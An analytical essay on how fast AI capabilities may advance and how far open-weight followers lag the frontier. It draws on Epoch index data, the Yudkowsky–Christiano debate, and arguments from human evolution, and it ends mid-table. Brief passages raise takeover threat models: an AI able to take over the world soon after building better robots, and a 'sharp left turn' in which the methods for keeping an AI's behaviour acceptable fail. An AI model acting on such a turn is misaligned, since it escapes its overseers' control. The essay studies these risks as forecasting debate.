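According to Epoch AI, the best AI score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A more recent Epoch AI analysis, using data from September 2026, divides the models by type instead of by date. The best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. The method Ho and colleagues developed for combining benchmarks doesn't assume anything about how capability changes over time, so the straight-line trend in the scores is a finding rather than a product of the method.

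At 15 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 5 points, about the difference between GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1), released four months later. If progress were three times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be 15 points, the difference between OpenAI's o3-pro (147.5) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (162.5), which came out a year apart. The follower's customers would then be about as far behind the best model as they would be with a year-old model at the current pace.

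However, Epoch AI reported an average gap of 8 points with its four-month lag, rather than 5. Most of the difference probably comes from its lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up, which shortens the lag but not the gap. Under the stricter rule, the lag is six months, which corresponds to about 7 points. Unusually fast progress in early 2026 could account for the rest. The record rose from 155.1 in December to 161.7 in April, a rate of 18 points a year.

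The lag can grow while the gap stays the same. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, its score of 157.3 was 5 points below the best closed model. The frontier had passed that level on 5 March, so the lag was 4.4 months. Epoch's data, which the researchers downloaded on 1 September, contain no new record after Kimi K3's release. By the end of August, its lag had therefore grown to almost six months, while the gap hadn't changed. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which is as wide as the gap.

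A long lag can also accompany a small gap if the leader has barely improved. On 22 July 2024, the best open-weight model in Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, was less than 5 points behind the frontier, but it scored slightly lower than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier. Two years later, on the day before Kimi K3 came out, the best open-weight model lagged by only about eight months but was more than 10 points behind. The gap had more than doubled while the lag shrank, so looking only at the lag would give the false impression that open models had moved closer to the frontier.

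### What happens to the lag if progress speeds up?

In the example where the gap grew from 5 points to 15, progress became three times as fast but copying did not. If the follower also copied three times as fast, its lag would shrink to about 40 days and the gap would stay at 5 points. Only some of the copying work may speed up, though. The middle column below assumes that half of a four-month lag shrinks as progress speeds up and the other half can't.

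| Frontier's rate of progress | Lag fixed at four months | Half of the lag can shrink | All of the lag can shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 4 months, 5 points | 4 months, 5 points | 4 months, 5 points |
| 45 points a year | 4 months, 15 points | 2.7 months, 10 points | 1.3 months, 5 points |
| 150 points a year | 4 months, 50 points | 2.2 months, 28 points | 0.4 months, 5 points |

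When only half of the lag can shrink, the follower takes less calendar time to reach the leader's current level, but the capability gap between them still grows. At very high speeds, nearly all of the remaining lag comes from steps that can't be shortened.

AI systems could speed up several steps of copying. They can read a rival's papers, test its model, suggest how its developers built it, and write code to reproduce a method. They could also produce training data and plan experiments, though the experiments still take computing time. Building a data centre is harder to speed up because it requires land, electrical equipment, chips and construction workers. A long training run falls in between. With twice as many chips it might finish in a little over half the time, but the copying firm has to have them.

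These limits also apply to the leader. If every advance required a new data centre, the leader could not triple its speed while construction took as long as before. The extra progress would have to come from something quicker, such as better training methods on its existing computers. A follower with similar computers could use the same methods as soon as it learned them, and its lag might shrink too. A follower that needs hardware the leader already owns is worse off, because it has to wait for construction while the leader keeps improving its methods.

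A follower can also make up for being late by using more hardware. In 2021, Christiano guessed that a year of software progress might be worth about as much as doubling the hardware. At that rate, a follower four months behind could match the leader by using about 26% more hardware. If software progress were three times as fast, the follower would need twice the leader's hardware. Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that better methods reduce the computing needed by a factor of 6 a year. On that estimate, the follower would need 1.8 times the leader's hardware at today's speed and six times the leader's hardware at triple speed. A follower that can't copy faster would then have to buy much more hardware, which takes the longest to build.

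The arrival of reasoning models was a partial test, because it made progress more than twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures: its general index, a mathematics index, and the length of tasks models can complete. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it has only about a year of data from before the change. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train on the results, so progress in other kinds of work may have sped up less.

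If the lag had shrunk in proportion to the faster progress, it would have fallen by more than half. Epoch instead reports an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. But the earlier average combines slow and fast periods, and the uncertainty in GPT-4's score makes the lag in the slow period hard to measure. The newsletter Interconnects puts the lag on Epoch's index at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The frontier rose at a fairly steady rate throughout that time, so we would expect a stable lag whether or not followers can speed up with the leader.

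## Would imitators have recognised the winning approach in time?

A four-month lag is measured from a success that rivals can already see, usually a high benchmark score. Yudkowsky's strongest reply to the imitation analogy is about the period before that success, when an approach still does worse than its competitors and nobody has a reason to copy it.

### Cheetahs Inc.

In the November 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a product, G, that brains make. G can produce other useful things, but it takes a lot of G before those things are better than what competitors already have. He said that humans were still not the fastest creatures on Earth as late as a thousand years ago.

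He then imagined natural selection with two abilities it lacks: copying competitors and investing where the returns are easy to predict. The owner of "Cheetahs Inc." wants faster cheetahs. He might envy falcons, and would certainly spend money on muscles and tendons, but he would see nothing worth copying in humans, who are slow runners. An owner who ranked a hundred species by top speed and imitated the best ten would never get to humans, and by the time humans built cars, it would be too late to start copying them.

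Christiano called this "silly", or at least in need of more analogy. He pointed out that humans are very good at breeding animals. If natural selection were an investor, we would have to explain why it didn't use some of that intelligence to improve its own breeding, which is much easier than building a car.

For a while neither man could tell what each part of the analogy stood for, so Christiano wrote out a version that made sense to him, and Yudkowsky accepted it.

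| In evolution | In AI |
|---|---|
| Selection makes cheetahs faster | Some engineers tinker with robots to make them more profitable |
| Selection makes human ancestors smarter | Other engineers work on general AI |
| Selection on cheetahs doesn't copy humans, who are slow | Robot makers don't copy general AI, which makes poor robots |
| Humans eventually build cars | General AI eventually builds better robots |

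Yudkowsky said that if AI followed this course exactly, a general AI would become able to build more profitable robots an hour before it could take over the world. He did not think that timing was the most likely, but said it was what had happened historically.

Humans outrunning cheetahs corresponds to AI working as a better robot, but Christiano cared more about when AI would replace the people who design the robots. To Yudkowsky, that sounded like a time when the world was about to end or already had. They agreed that this stage was important but disagreed about how long it would last.

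Yudkowsky also thought that factory robots and general AI are separate branches of technology, so money spent on one does little for the other. Christiano thought this was mistaken, but said he would reject Yudkowsky's conclusion even if the premise were true. He argued that general AI will be mediocre before it is great, and that a mediocre version will already be "spectacularly valuable" for speeding up research, mostly on AI itself. Investors would have a reason to pay for it long before it made a decent robot. Christiano said he could sympathise with Yudkowsky's view only if he also assumed that general AI is close to runaway improvement by the time it becomes useful.

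At the end of the conversation, Christiano claimed that a human brain in an elephant's body would, after some practice, beat real elephants without using any tools. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether Christiano's whole view depended on it. If better brains improve how an animal moves at every stage, Cheetahs Inc. has a reason to copy humans early. Yudkowsky then had to leave for a call, and they did not resolve the disagreement. Christiano added that he would like to hear from someone who knows about animal intelligence, though he worried that such people tend to be biased in favour of animals.

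### Horses and cars

Christiano had said that nobody invests in making better cheetahs. Gwern objected in the comments that people have done so for thousands of years by breeding horses. Armies wanted fast horses for chariots and cavalry, and aristocrats ruined themselves racing them. Gwern says that breeders have made horses about 25% faster since the mid-1800s, and that quarter horses, which race over short distances, now reach 55 miles an hour, compared with about 60 for a cheetah.

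Then cars and aircraft far outperformed horses. Gwern argued that anyone who had forecast the future of transport from steady improvements in horses would have been completely wrong, and so would an investor who had bought shares in the best buggy-whip makers.

Christiano agreed that a faster-improving method often overtakes an established one, and he expects AI to replace human workers in much the same way. But he thought cars had displaced horses slowly, after a long series of poor cars. The dates support his view, since Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886 and Ford introduced the Model T in 1908. That gave horse breeders 22 years to notice the threat.

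Another commenter thought the poor quality of early cars strengthened Gwern's case. Few people invest in a technology while it is worse than its rival, so many improvements are still to be found when everyone switches to it, which makes the change more abrupt. The commenter added that such upsets can matter most even if they are rare, because a few technologies account for much of the total impact.

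The history of cars shows that people in an established industry can overlook its successor even when other investors recognise it. By 1908, the United States had roughly 250 car makers. A developer in a similar position with general AI would have plenty of competitors, even if every maker of specialised robots ignored general AI.

Another commenter asked about algorithms, where a single idea can bring an enormous gain. A simple sorting method takes around a trillion steps to sort a million items. Merge sort, which John von Neumann wrote down in 1945, takes about 20 million, or 50,000 times fewer. Christiano answered that researchers usually find a fairly good algorithm early on and then improve it slowly. His rough guess was that about 10% of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps.

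He meant 10% on a logarithmic scale. If a program becomes 1,000 times faster, jumps would account for a factor of 2 and gradual improvements for a factor of 500. Christiano said his knowledge of the subject wasn't deep, and the percentage depends on how large a step must be to count as a jump. The commenter conceded that performance rises more smoothly than ideas arrive, because turning an idea into results takes money and work.

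### How well does the research market price unproven ideas?

One commenter said the disagreement came down to how efficient and accurate the market for AI research is. In an efficient market, investors would fund an idea according to its prospects, before anyone had shown that it worked.

Christiano claimed that higher stakes attract more speculative investment, because a larger payoff justifies testing less likely ideas. Suppose it costs $50 million to test an idea that would be worth $10 billion if it succeeded. The test is worth paying for if the chance of success is above 0.5%. If success would be worth $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.005%. An investor could then test a thousand ideas for $50 billion and come out far ahead even if only one worked. Christiano accepted that people may fail to see that a field is about to become profitable, but thought this gets less likely as the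 stakes rise.

The calculation assumes that investors can see the prize and know which ideas to test, but the owner of Cheetahs Inc. could do neither. A commenter also pointed out that even a very well-run field can leave some people knowing much more than others. A researcher may have good reasons to believe in an approach, based on years of specialised work, and still be unable to convince anyone who could fund it.

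Christiano's answer to the cheetah problem therefore depends on transformative AI coming from the mainstream rather than from what Yudkowsky called "a weird corner". Christiano called something like that "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He ranked several fields from least to most crowded: EfficientZero's Atari task, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He placed transformative AI as far more crowded than any of them. A big AI application from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

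One critic replied that this depends on where we draw the boundaries of a field. When the Wright brothers started, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on balloons and airships. After any surprise, a defender of Christiano's view could say that the winner's small field had been uncrowded. Christiano answered that a breakthrough in solar panels or semiconductors could also come from a neglected area. He argued that if such breakthroughs were common, they would account for a large share of past technological progress, but he thinks they account for very little.

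Another defender of gradual progress offered a version that is easier to test, in which a new approach starts out poor but improves faster than the old one. An outside observer can therefore tell from the trends, at least three years before transformative AI arrives, that the new approach will win. Rivals would have those three years to both recognise and reproduce it.

### The bet on scaling, 2018 to 2022

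OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion. The company was betting that language models would keep improving as it made them bigger and trained them on more text. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates that the computing for GPT-3 cost $49 million, including $12 million for the final training run.

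Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was slow to see the value of this kind of work. Like the owner of Cheetahs Inc., he judged it by what it could do at the time. In June 2019 he sent his chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates an email expressing his fear that Microsoft was falling drastically behind (Confino 2024). According to Quartz, Scott wrote that he had at first been "highly dismissive" of the efforts of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. He had seen programs competing at games and thought they were stunts. He changed his mind when the laboratories used the infrastructure they had built for games to make language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate.

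Microsoft recognised BERT, a language model from Google, much sooner. Google published it in October 2018, and Scott wrote eight months later that Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Microsoft must therefore have begun within about two months of publication. BERT had set records on standard tests, which made its success easy for competitors to see.

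Microsoft also bet on scaling by investing in OpenAI. Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* says the alarm in these emails led to Microsoft's first investment in the company, of $1 billion. Microsoft announced it in July 2019, ten months before GPT-3 and more than three years before ChatGPT. The investment was about 20 times the estimated computing cost of GPT-3. Christiano expected this kind of early speculative investment, although it took a scare about Google to prompt it.

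GPT-3 was harder to recognise as a success than BERT. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, it scored about 72 when given a few examples of each task, while the best specially trained model scored about 89. A company that wanted the highest score had no reason to copy GPT-3, even though one model could now attempt many tasks without special training for each one.

DeepMind took seven months to surpass GPT-3, with Gopher. It had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, soon after a researcher joined from OpenAI in October 2019, so it had recognised the approach early. Google's own research group took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with PaLM. Rethink Priorities concludes that both already had the necessary engineers, data and computers, but were held back because they hadn't realised how useful such models would be, or how predictably they would improve with size.

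Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, shows the two delays most clearly. Meta published it 23 months after GPT-3, but the project took only 78 days, including 33 days of training. About 17 months passed before the project began, and nearly four more months passed between the end of training and publication.

Failing to recognise the approach doesn't explain all of those 17 months. New chips were up to six times as efficient for this work, and Nvidia had published software for training very large models. Rethink Priorities puts Meta's total computing cost at $6 million, about an eighth of OpenAI's, so Meta saved a lot of money by starting late, whether or not it meant to.

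EleutherAI, by contrast, recognised the approach from the start but lacked the computing power to match GPT-3. This group of independent researchers was founded to replicate the model. It relied on donated computing, and by early 2022 it had managed only a 20-billion-parameter model that performed worse than GPT-3.

| Follower | Time to recognise the approach and start | Time to reproduce the result |
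|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, copying BERT | At most about two months | About six months |
| DeepMind, after GPT-3 | None, since it had already started | Seven months from GPT-3's publication |
| Google, after GPT-3 | Probably most of 18 months | Probably the smaller part |
| Meta, after GPT-3 | About 17 months, partly a wait for better tools | 78 days |
| EleutherAI, after GPT-3 | Almost none | Had not succeeded by late 2022 |

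For Google and Meta, recognising the approach and deciding to pursue it took much longer than the work itself. Both companies employed some of the world's best AI researchers, yet they made the mistake Yudkowsky described. But it lasted about a year and a half, and not everyone made it. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, someone else would have discovered a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling trends behind it within about six months, with a plausible range of one to 18 months.

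OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people could then see what a large language model was good for. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later. Google could respond so quickly because it had already spent years building language models.

### Reasoning models, September 2024 to January 2025

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It kept most of the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. But it said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and it published charts in which scores rose with more training and more time to think. Rivals therefore knew roughly what the approach was and that it worked.

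DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. By late November several other groups had also claimed to reproduce some of o1's abilities, and one took a shortcut by distilling o1. DeepSeek released its finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview.

The ten weeks before DeepSeek's preview covered both recognising the approach and building a first version, so recognition took less than ten weeks. It may have taken no time, because DeepSeek had already published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) described Moonshot's reasoning model within two days of R1's release and claimed that the model matched o1. Neither company had time to copy the other's finished model, so both must have been working on the problem for some time.

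DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the final training run of the model R1 was built on. These figures leave out staff, earlier experiments and failed attempts. For GPT-3, the estimated computing bill, including experiments and failures, was about four times the cost of the final run.

R1 had not quite caught up with OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged in *On DeepSeek's r1* that its answers were a notch below o1's, though it was much cheaper. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December. Press reports in November 2023 had also mentioned an OpenAI reasoning project called Q*. If this was an early form of o1, as later reports said, OpenAI privately had something for rivals to copy at least 14 months before R1 came out.

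Rivals recognised reasoning models within ten weeks, whereas Google and Meta had taken well over a year to act on GPT-3. Christiano could attribute the difference to the money and attention that AI had attracted since ChatGPT. Yudkowsky could reply that o1 immediately scored far better than earlier models at mathematics, so copying it required no foresight. Both explanations fit these two cases. An approach that did poorly on every popular benchmark at first would be a better test, because even a crowded field might ignore it.

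### Christiano's forecast for translation

Yudkowsky had also asked Christiano in 2021 for a prediction they could check. He wanted to know whether he would be able to hire an artist in 2024 who spoke no English and converse with them almost seamlessly through a machine translator.

Christiano's median forecast was real-time translation about as good as an above-average bilingual speaker typing out what they heard. He thought spoken translation would probably work too, with longer delays and at higher cost, but that ordinary video calls would not include it. He guessed Google would have a fairly large lead, translation of this quality would cost about one cent a word, and revenue would be in the tens of millions of dollars a year. He warned that he wasn't thinking hard and that his answers would be easy to beat.

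He was broadly right about the technology. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o interpreting aloud between an English speaker and an Italian speaker. Google Meet and Zoom already offered translated captions, but Meet didn't add spoken translation until 2025.

His guesses about the business were less accurate. At GPT-4o's launch prices, translating a word of text cost about $0.00003, nearly 400 times less than he had predicted. Google had strong competition from OpenAI and from DeepL, a German translation company. Investors valued DeepL at $2 billion in May 2024, which suggests that the market is larger than tens of millions of dollars.

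Yudkowsky looked at GPT-3 and concluded that a model with so much knowledge of language must be close to translating very well, but he thought people could fail to notice this for arbitrarily long. Christiano's "boring" recipe for translation also began with training a large language model, so the two disagreed less about the technique than about how soon others would adopt it. Christiano was right about the timing, since people noticed within three years.

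### Is the field crowded enough in 2026?

Christiano compared the field that would produce transformative AI with language modelling in 2021, which he thought was far less crowded. He estimated that language modelling was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry, which had sales of about $550 billion that year. That implies a size of $55 million to $550 million. In January 2025, Microsoft alone said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year. Much of that pays for running models rather than research, but large language models now meet his condition by a wide margin. The field is also crowded in the ordinary sense, since several American and Chinese companies release competing models within months of one another.

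If transformative AI grows out of today's language models, it will come from the mainstream, as Christiano assumed. But that wouldn't guarantee that someone is funding every other approach, or that funders would recognise a better one.

Yudkowsky's scenario also doesn't require a neglected field. The day after the conversation about cheetahs, he said that a small group could still overtake the large laboratories, but that he no longer mainly expected this. He was drafting a story in which Google Brain publishes a technique that looks like a 20% improvement. Another well-funded project then adapts it to let an AI keep learning as it works, which no one had managed before. Every rival can read the paper the day it comes out, but most notice only the 20% improvement.

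## Does the jump from apes to humans show that AI will jump?

In Yudkowsky's story, a technique that looks like a 20% improvement lets an AI do something new. He thinks AI research could include a step like this because human evolution did. Humans and chimpanzees separated so recently that most of the genes that build their brains are still similar. Yet only humans build nuclear plants. If a fairly small genetic change made humans so much more powerful, a fairly small change to an AI might make it much more powerful too.

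In the September 2021 comments by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky roughly estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. If AI works this way, a rival only four months behind could copy everything it sees and still lack the small advance that would account for most of the impact.

### What was evolution selecting for?

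Christiano had answered this argument three years earlier in *Takeoff speeds*. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building up culture, so natural selection had done little to improve these abilities. Suppose there were 50 easy ways to make an ape better at using tools. If tool use had always mattered, apes would have gained them one by one over millions of years. If it began to matter only recently, nearly all 50 were still available, and human ancestors could acquire them quickly.

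Selection also acts mostly on individuals. Teaching could stay rare even where it would have helped everyone, because a teacher gains almost nothing from the large benefit to the group.

Developers, by contrast, want useful AI at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. Features that nobody is trying to improve may change abruptly, as they often do in other technologies.

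Christiano also argued that his explanation limits how much we can learn from the human case. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that intelligence comes in big jumps, which would make something like the human leap certain. Suppose also that if intelligence doesn't come in jumps, there is a 30% chance that changing selection would still have produced the leap. Learning that the leap happened then raises the 20% to 45%. If we lower the 30% to 3%, the 20% rises to 89% instead. Yudkowsky thought that theories which explain away the few contrary examples often don't deserve high odds.

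In his main reply, he wrote that natural selection works by adding genes, and not too many of them. Adding those few to an animal whose other genes had all been good for living as an ape produced one that could learn chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. Its brain had evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, and happened to work for these subjects too. So a small addition to some designs for a mind can produce a great many new abilities, whatever selection was favouring when it found those designs.

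That is a good reason to think such steps exist, but a weaker reason to think developers will happen to discover one late. Christiano expected developers to make their systems more general as soon as it was useful, even if that made them slower or more expensive, so the first general AI would be weaker than a human. Yudkowsky called this very plausible, but he expected the project that built it to follow such an exciting result with 100 times as much computing, and he saw no reason why the weak stage had to last for years.

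Yudkowsky also conceded that AI training may approach generality somewhat more gradually than evolution did, if developers use "giant layer cakes of transformers", as nearly all makers of large language models still do.

### Did humans just get bigger brains?

The forecast for AI depends on what the extra genes did, though Yudkowsky's reply does not. An obvious possibility is that they built bigger brains. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chimpanzees about 28 billion.

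The researcher Carl Shulman presented evidence on this question in a conversation with Yudkowsky (*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*). Neuron counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel suggest that primate brains gain unusually little mass as they add neurons. Brain mass grows with the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. A rodent with ten times as many neurons would need a brain 40 times as heavy, while a primate would need one only 13 times as heavy. Closely packed neurons can also exchange signals faster.

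Total brain size can be a poor guide to intelligence, as elephants show. An elephant's brain weighs about 2.5 times as much as a human's and has three times as many neurons, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, apparently because the trunk is so complicated to control. The human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's, in half the mass. Shulman also suggested that elephants and orcas may benefit several times less from intelligence than humans do, because they have no hands. That fits Christiano's account, in which how an animal lives determines whether selection favours a better brain.

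Ajeya Cotra, another participant in these discussions, asked why Yudkowsky's view of evolution implied that a giant innovation in AI had to lie in the future. As she understood him, he no longer placed evolution's giant innovation between chimpanzees and humans but much earlier, somewhere between dinosaurs and some bird or primate, and thought it had let brains benefit more from growing. She suggested that the counterpart in AI might have been the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the procedure for working out how each parameter affects a network's errors.

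If Cotra is right, the change from chimpanzee to human corresponds to making a network about three times as large. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. But it did not surpass GPT-2 by as much as humans surpassed chimpanzees, although Yudkowsky remarked that many abilities seemed to click at once.

But brain size is only part of the explanation. Among humans, brain volume correlates at only 0.3 to 0.4 with measures of mental ability, so it accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation. Shulman and Yudkowsky also disagreed about much else, and Shulman said the evidence fits the comparison with AI scaling but doesn't conclusively establish it.

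### Why do other animals lack advanced culture?

People had brains of about the modern size for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. Their knowledge grew in the meantime. According to *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, chimpanzees maintain simple traditions, while humans keep improving theirs beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime. Other animals do innovate, but they mostly don't pass on complex skills accurately.

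In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo used this difference to examine Christiano's argument. He thinks chimpanzees have good social skills and fairly good general abilities, such as memory, but seriously lack the skills for culture, which include language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can form words, have no simple language of their own. Ngo considered three possible reasons for this and gave a rough probability that each is the most important.

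| Why other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills aren't very useful until an animal is close to human in other ways | 40% | Usefulness may rise sharply even if developers aim for it throughout |
| The skills would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour them | 45% | Christiano is right that the leap came from earlier neglect |
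| The skills are too complex to evolve without other near-human abilities | 15% | Important abilities may arrive quickly once the groundwork exists |

Natural selection might neglect language because a speaker needs a listener, and a listener has to worry about lies. But Ngo points out that many kinds of altruism overcame similar problems, perhaps by starting among relatives. If simple culture would have helped chimpanzees more than the altruism they do show, it's odd that they never developed it. He still thought neglect was the most likely explanation, because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

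In the comments he reframed the question by imagining that someone bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they had one. Christiano would expect much steadier progress than humans made, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar leap.

### What happens when copying gets a little more accurate

Ngo's case for a sharp rise in usefulness relies on Lewis and Laland's 2012 paper, *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. They conclude from a formal model that accurate copying is the main driver of human cumulative culture. Combining existing traits matters less, and inventing entirely new ones hardly seems to matter.

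Suppose one person in each generation learns a skill from one person in the previous generation, and the skill dies out the first time someone fails to learn it correctly. If *p* is the chance of learning it correctly, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − *p*) generations.

| Copying fidelity | Average survival | In years, at 25 per generation | Chance of surviving 50 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
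| 90% | 10 generations | 250 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 20 generations | 500 | 8% |
| 99% | 100 generations | 2,500 | 61% |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the errors and so doubles the time in which someone might improve the skill.

The effect is larger if people also combine old skills into new ones. Suppose a group adds 7% to its stock of skills in each generation this way. With 90% fidelity it loses 10%, so the stock shrinks by 3% a generation. With 95% fidelity it loses only 5%, so the stock grows by 2% a generation, or about sevenfold in 100 generations. Yudkowsky used nuclear reactors to make a similar point about self-improving AI. A reactor in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones is very similar to one in which each leads to 1.001, but only the second has a growing chain reaction.

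*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) reports a threshold in computer simulations of evolving animals. When they already learned mostly from one another, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once the animals copied with more than 85% fidelity. When they started out learning mostly by themselves, fidelity had to be nearly 100%, because the animals around the first good imitator knew little worth copying. The researchers think the second starting point is more plausible, but acknowledge that their assumptions may exaggerate the effect.

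Both men can use this result. It helps Christiano because developers, unlike natural selection, can tolerate a poor system for a while if they know what they are aiming for. But it also helps his opponent, because in the example with the 7% gain, even if an engineer raised fidelity by only one percentage point a year, the stock of skills would shrink for years and then begin to grow without limit.

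Ngo doubted that aiming for usefulness protects developers from such surprises. Developers often train an AI on something easy to measure and hope that other skills follow, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. Usefulness is then partly a side effect, as intelligence was in evolution. A new idea may also cause a larger jump if it comes late. An idea that doubles what a developer gets from its computing adds much more after computing has grown a hundredfold than before.

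One commenter objected that what is being selected for matters more than how skillfully the selection is done. The commenter expected steady progress even if developers were as blind as evolution, as long as they kept the most useful systems. Ngo himself mentions another reason to expect smooth progress. People can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, so an AI with large gaps in its abilities can still be worth paying for, whereas an animal with large gaps dies.

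Ngo thought there was only a 30% chance that developers would continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. This made him only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff, because he was considering a reply to an objection to one argument among many.

### Learning that died with the learner

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, thinks culture explains the human leap so completely that we can learn nothing about AI from that leap. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he responds to Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's general ability suddenly increases and the methods for keeping its behaviour acceptable stop working.

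Pope starts by comparing how often brains and genes change. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. For most of history, death erased nearly everything a brain had learned, and only the small genetic change remained. Once humans could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times as fast as genes. On Pope's account, individual brains had been improving smoothly all along, and the jump came when their learning began to accumulate.

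AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing into one large training run, rather than training millions of small models, deleting each one and keeping a slight change to the design. They do train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses far more computing than the last. If every model used four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used a third as much as the newest. Recovering all of that work would help by a third, which is far less than a factor of 100,000.

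When a language model works out a problem for one user, it still normally keeps nothing of what it learned in its parameters after the conversation ends. Developers can save conversations and train later models on them, so the loss isn't as complete as it was for animals. But the technique in Yudkowsky's story, which lets an AI keep learning as it works, would remove a limit much like the one that Pope says held animals back.

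Pope grants that AI could take off quickly in two other ways. AI systems might do AI research, with progress speeding up once they contribute more than people do, or they might seek out new training data. He expects either to be less abrupt than the jump from apes to humans, and thinks researchers can test both on existing systems first.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied that these two routes closely resemble human culture. He compared AI systems that work out how to train AI to people working out how to teach people, and AI systems that collect training data to parents and teachers preparing lessons. Pope answered that the first resemblance is weak and the second moderate, and that resemblance isn't the right test. He would build causal models of human evolution and of AI development, and apply evidence from evolution to AI only for the factors they share. This gives him conclusions such as "more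 optimization power leads to faster progress", which nobody disputes.

Mowshowitz also argued that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, a sudden leap in AI would seem less likely, so the leap that did happen in human history must make one seem more likely. Pope replied that such a gradual history was close to impossible and would have contradicted his whole understanding of how learning systems improve.

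Mowshowitz and Pope can both be right, because how much we should update depends on how surprising the human leap was. Say we start with a 30% chance that AI will leap, and would have lowered it to 10% if human history had been gradual. If we had given a gradual history a 50% chance, learning that humans leapt raises the 30% to 50%. If we had given it only a 2% chance, learning that humans leapt raises the 30% to 30.4%. So Mowshowitz's logic is sound, but if Pope has correctly explained why humans were bound to leap, we learn almost nothing about AI from the fact that they did.

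### A leap made by copying

If culture made humans powerful, then humans succeeded by doing what Christiano says firms do, copying what works and adding to it. The brain that made this possible evolved genetically, but people could learn to farm or make hand axes from others besides their parents. Yudkowsky's example of one corporation beating all the others therefore also shows how much imitation can achieve. Christiano's contrast between natural selection and managers copying each other fits the genetic part of human history much better than the cultural part.

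Copying makes those who can do it more alike and puts them further ahead of everyone else. Imitation put humans far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not join in, so the human case is not an argument that the AI race will be close. Competing AI developers read the same papers, hire from one another and test one another's models, so they resemble neighbouring human groups more than they resemble humans and apes. That would change if one company's AI systems began learning mainly from one another and their discoveries stayed inside the company.

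In a later discussion of the 2021 exchange, one participant argued that cumulative culture can only begin once, so an AI slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge would join the existing human economy, much as a brilliant professor does, rather than found a separate civilisation. Another participant replied that biology slows humans down, because they sleep, age, die and can't run copies of themselves, and that an AI without those limits might do within one system what took humans a whole society.

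### How often does technology jump?

Evolution produced human-level intelligence only once, but there are many cases of technological progress to study. The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 historical trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress came. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, 100 years of progress have taken five years, so the jump is 95 years.

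The researchers found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. The table also includes doubtful jumps. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so ordinary trends probably contain fewer.

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of at least 10 years | With a jump of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
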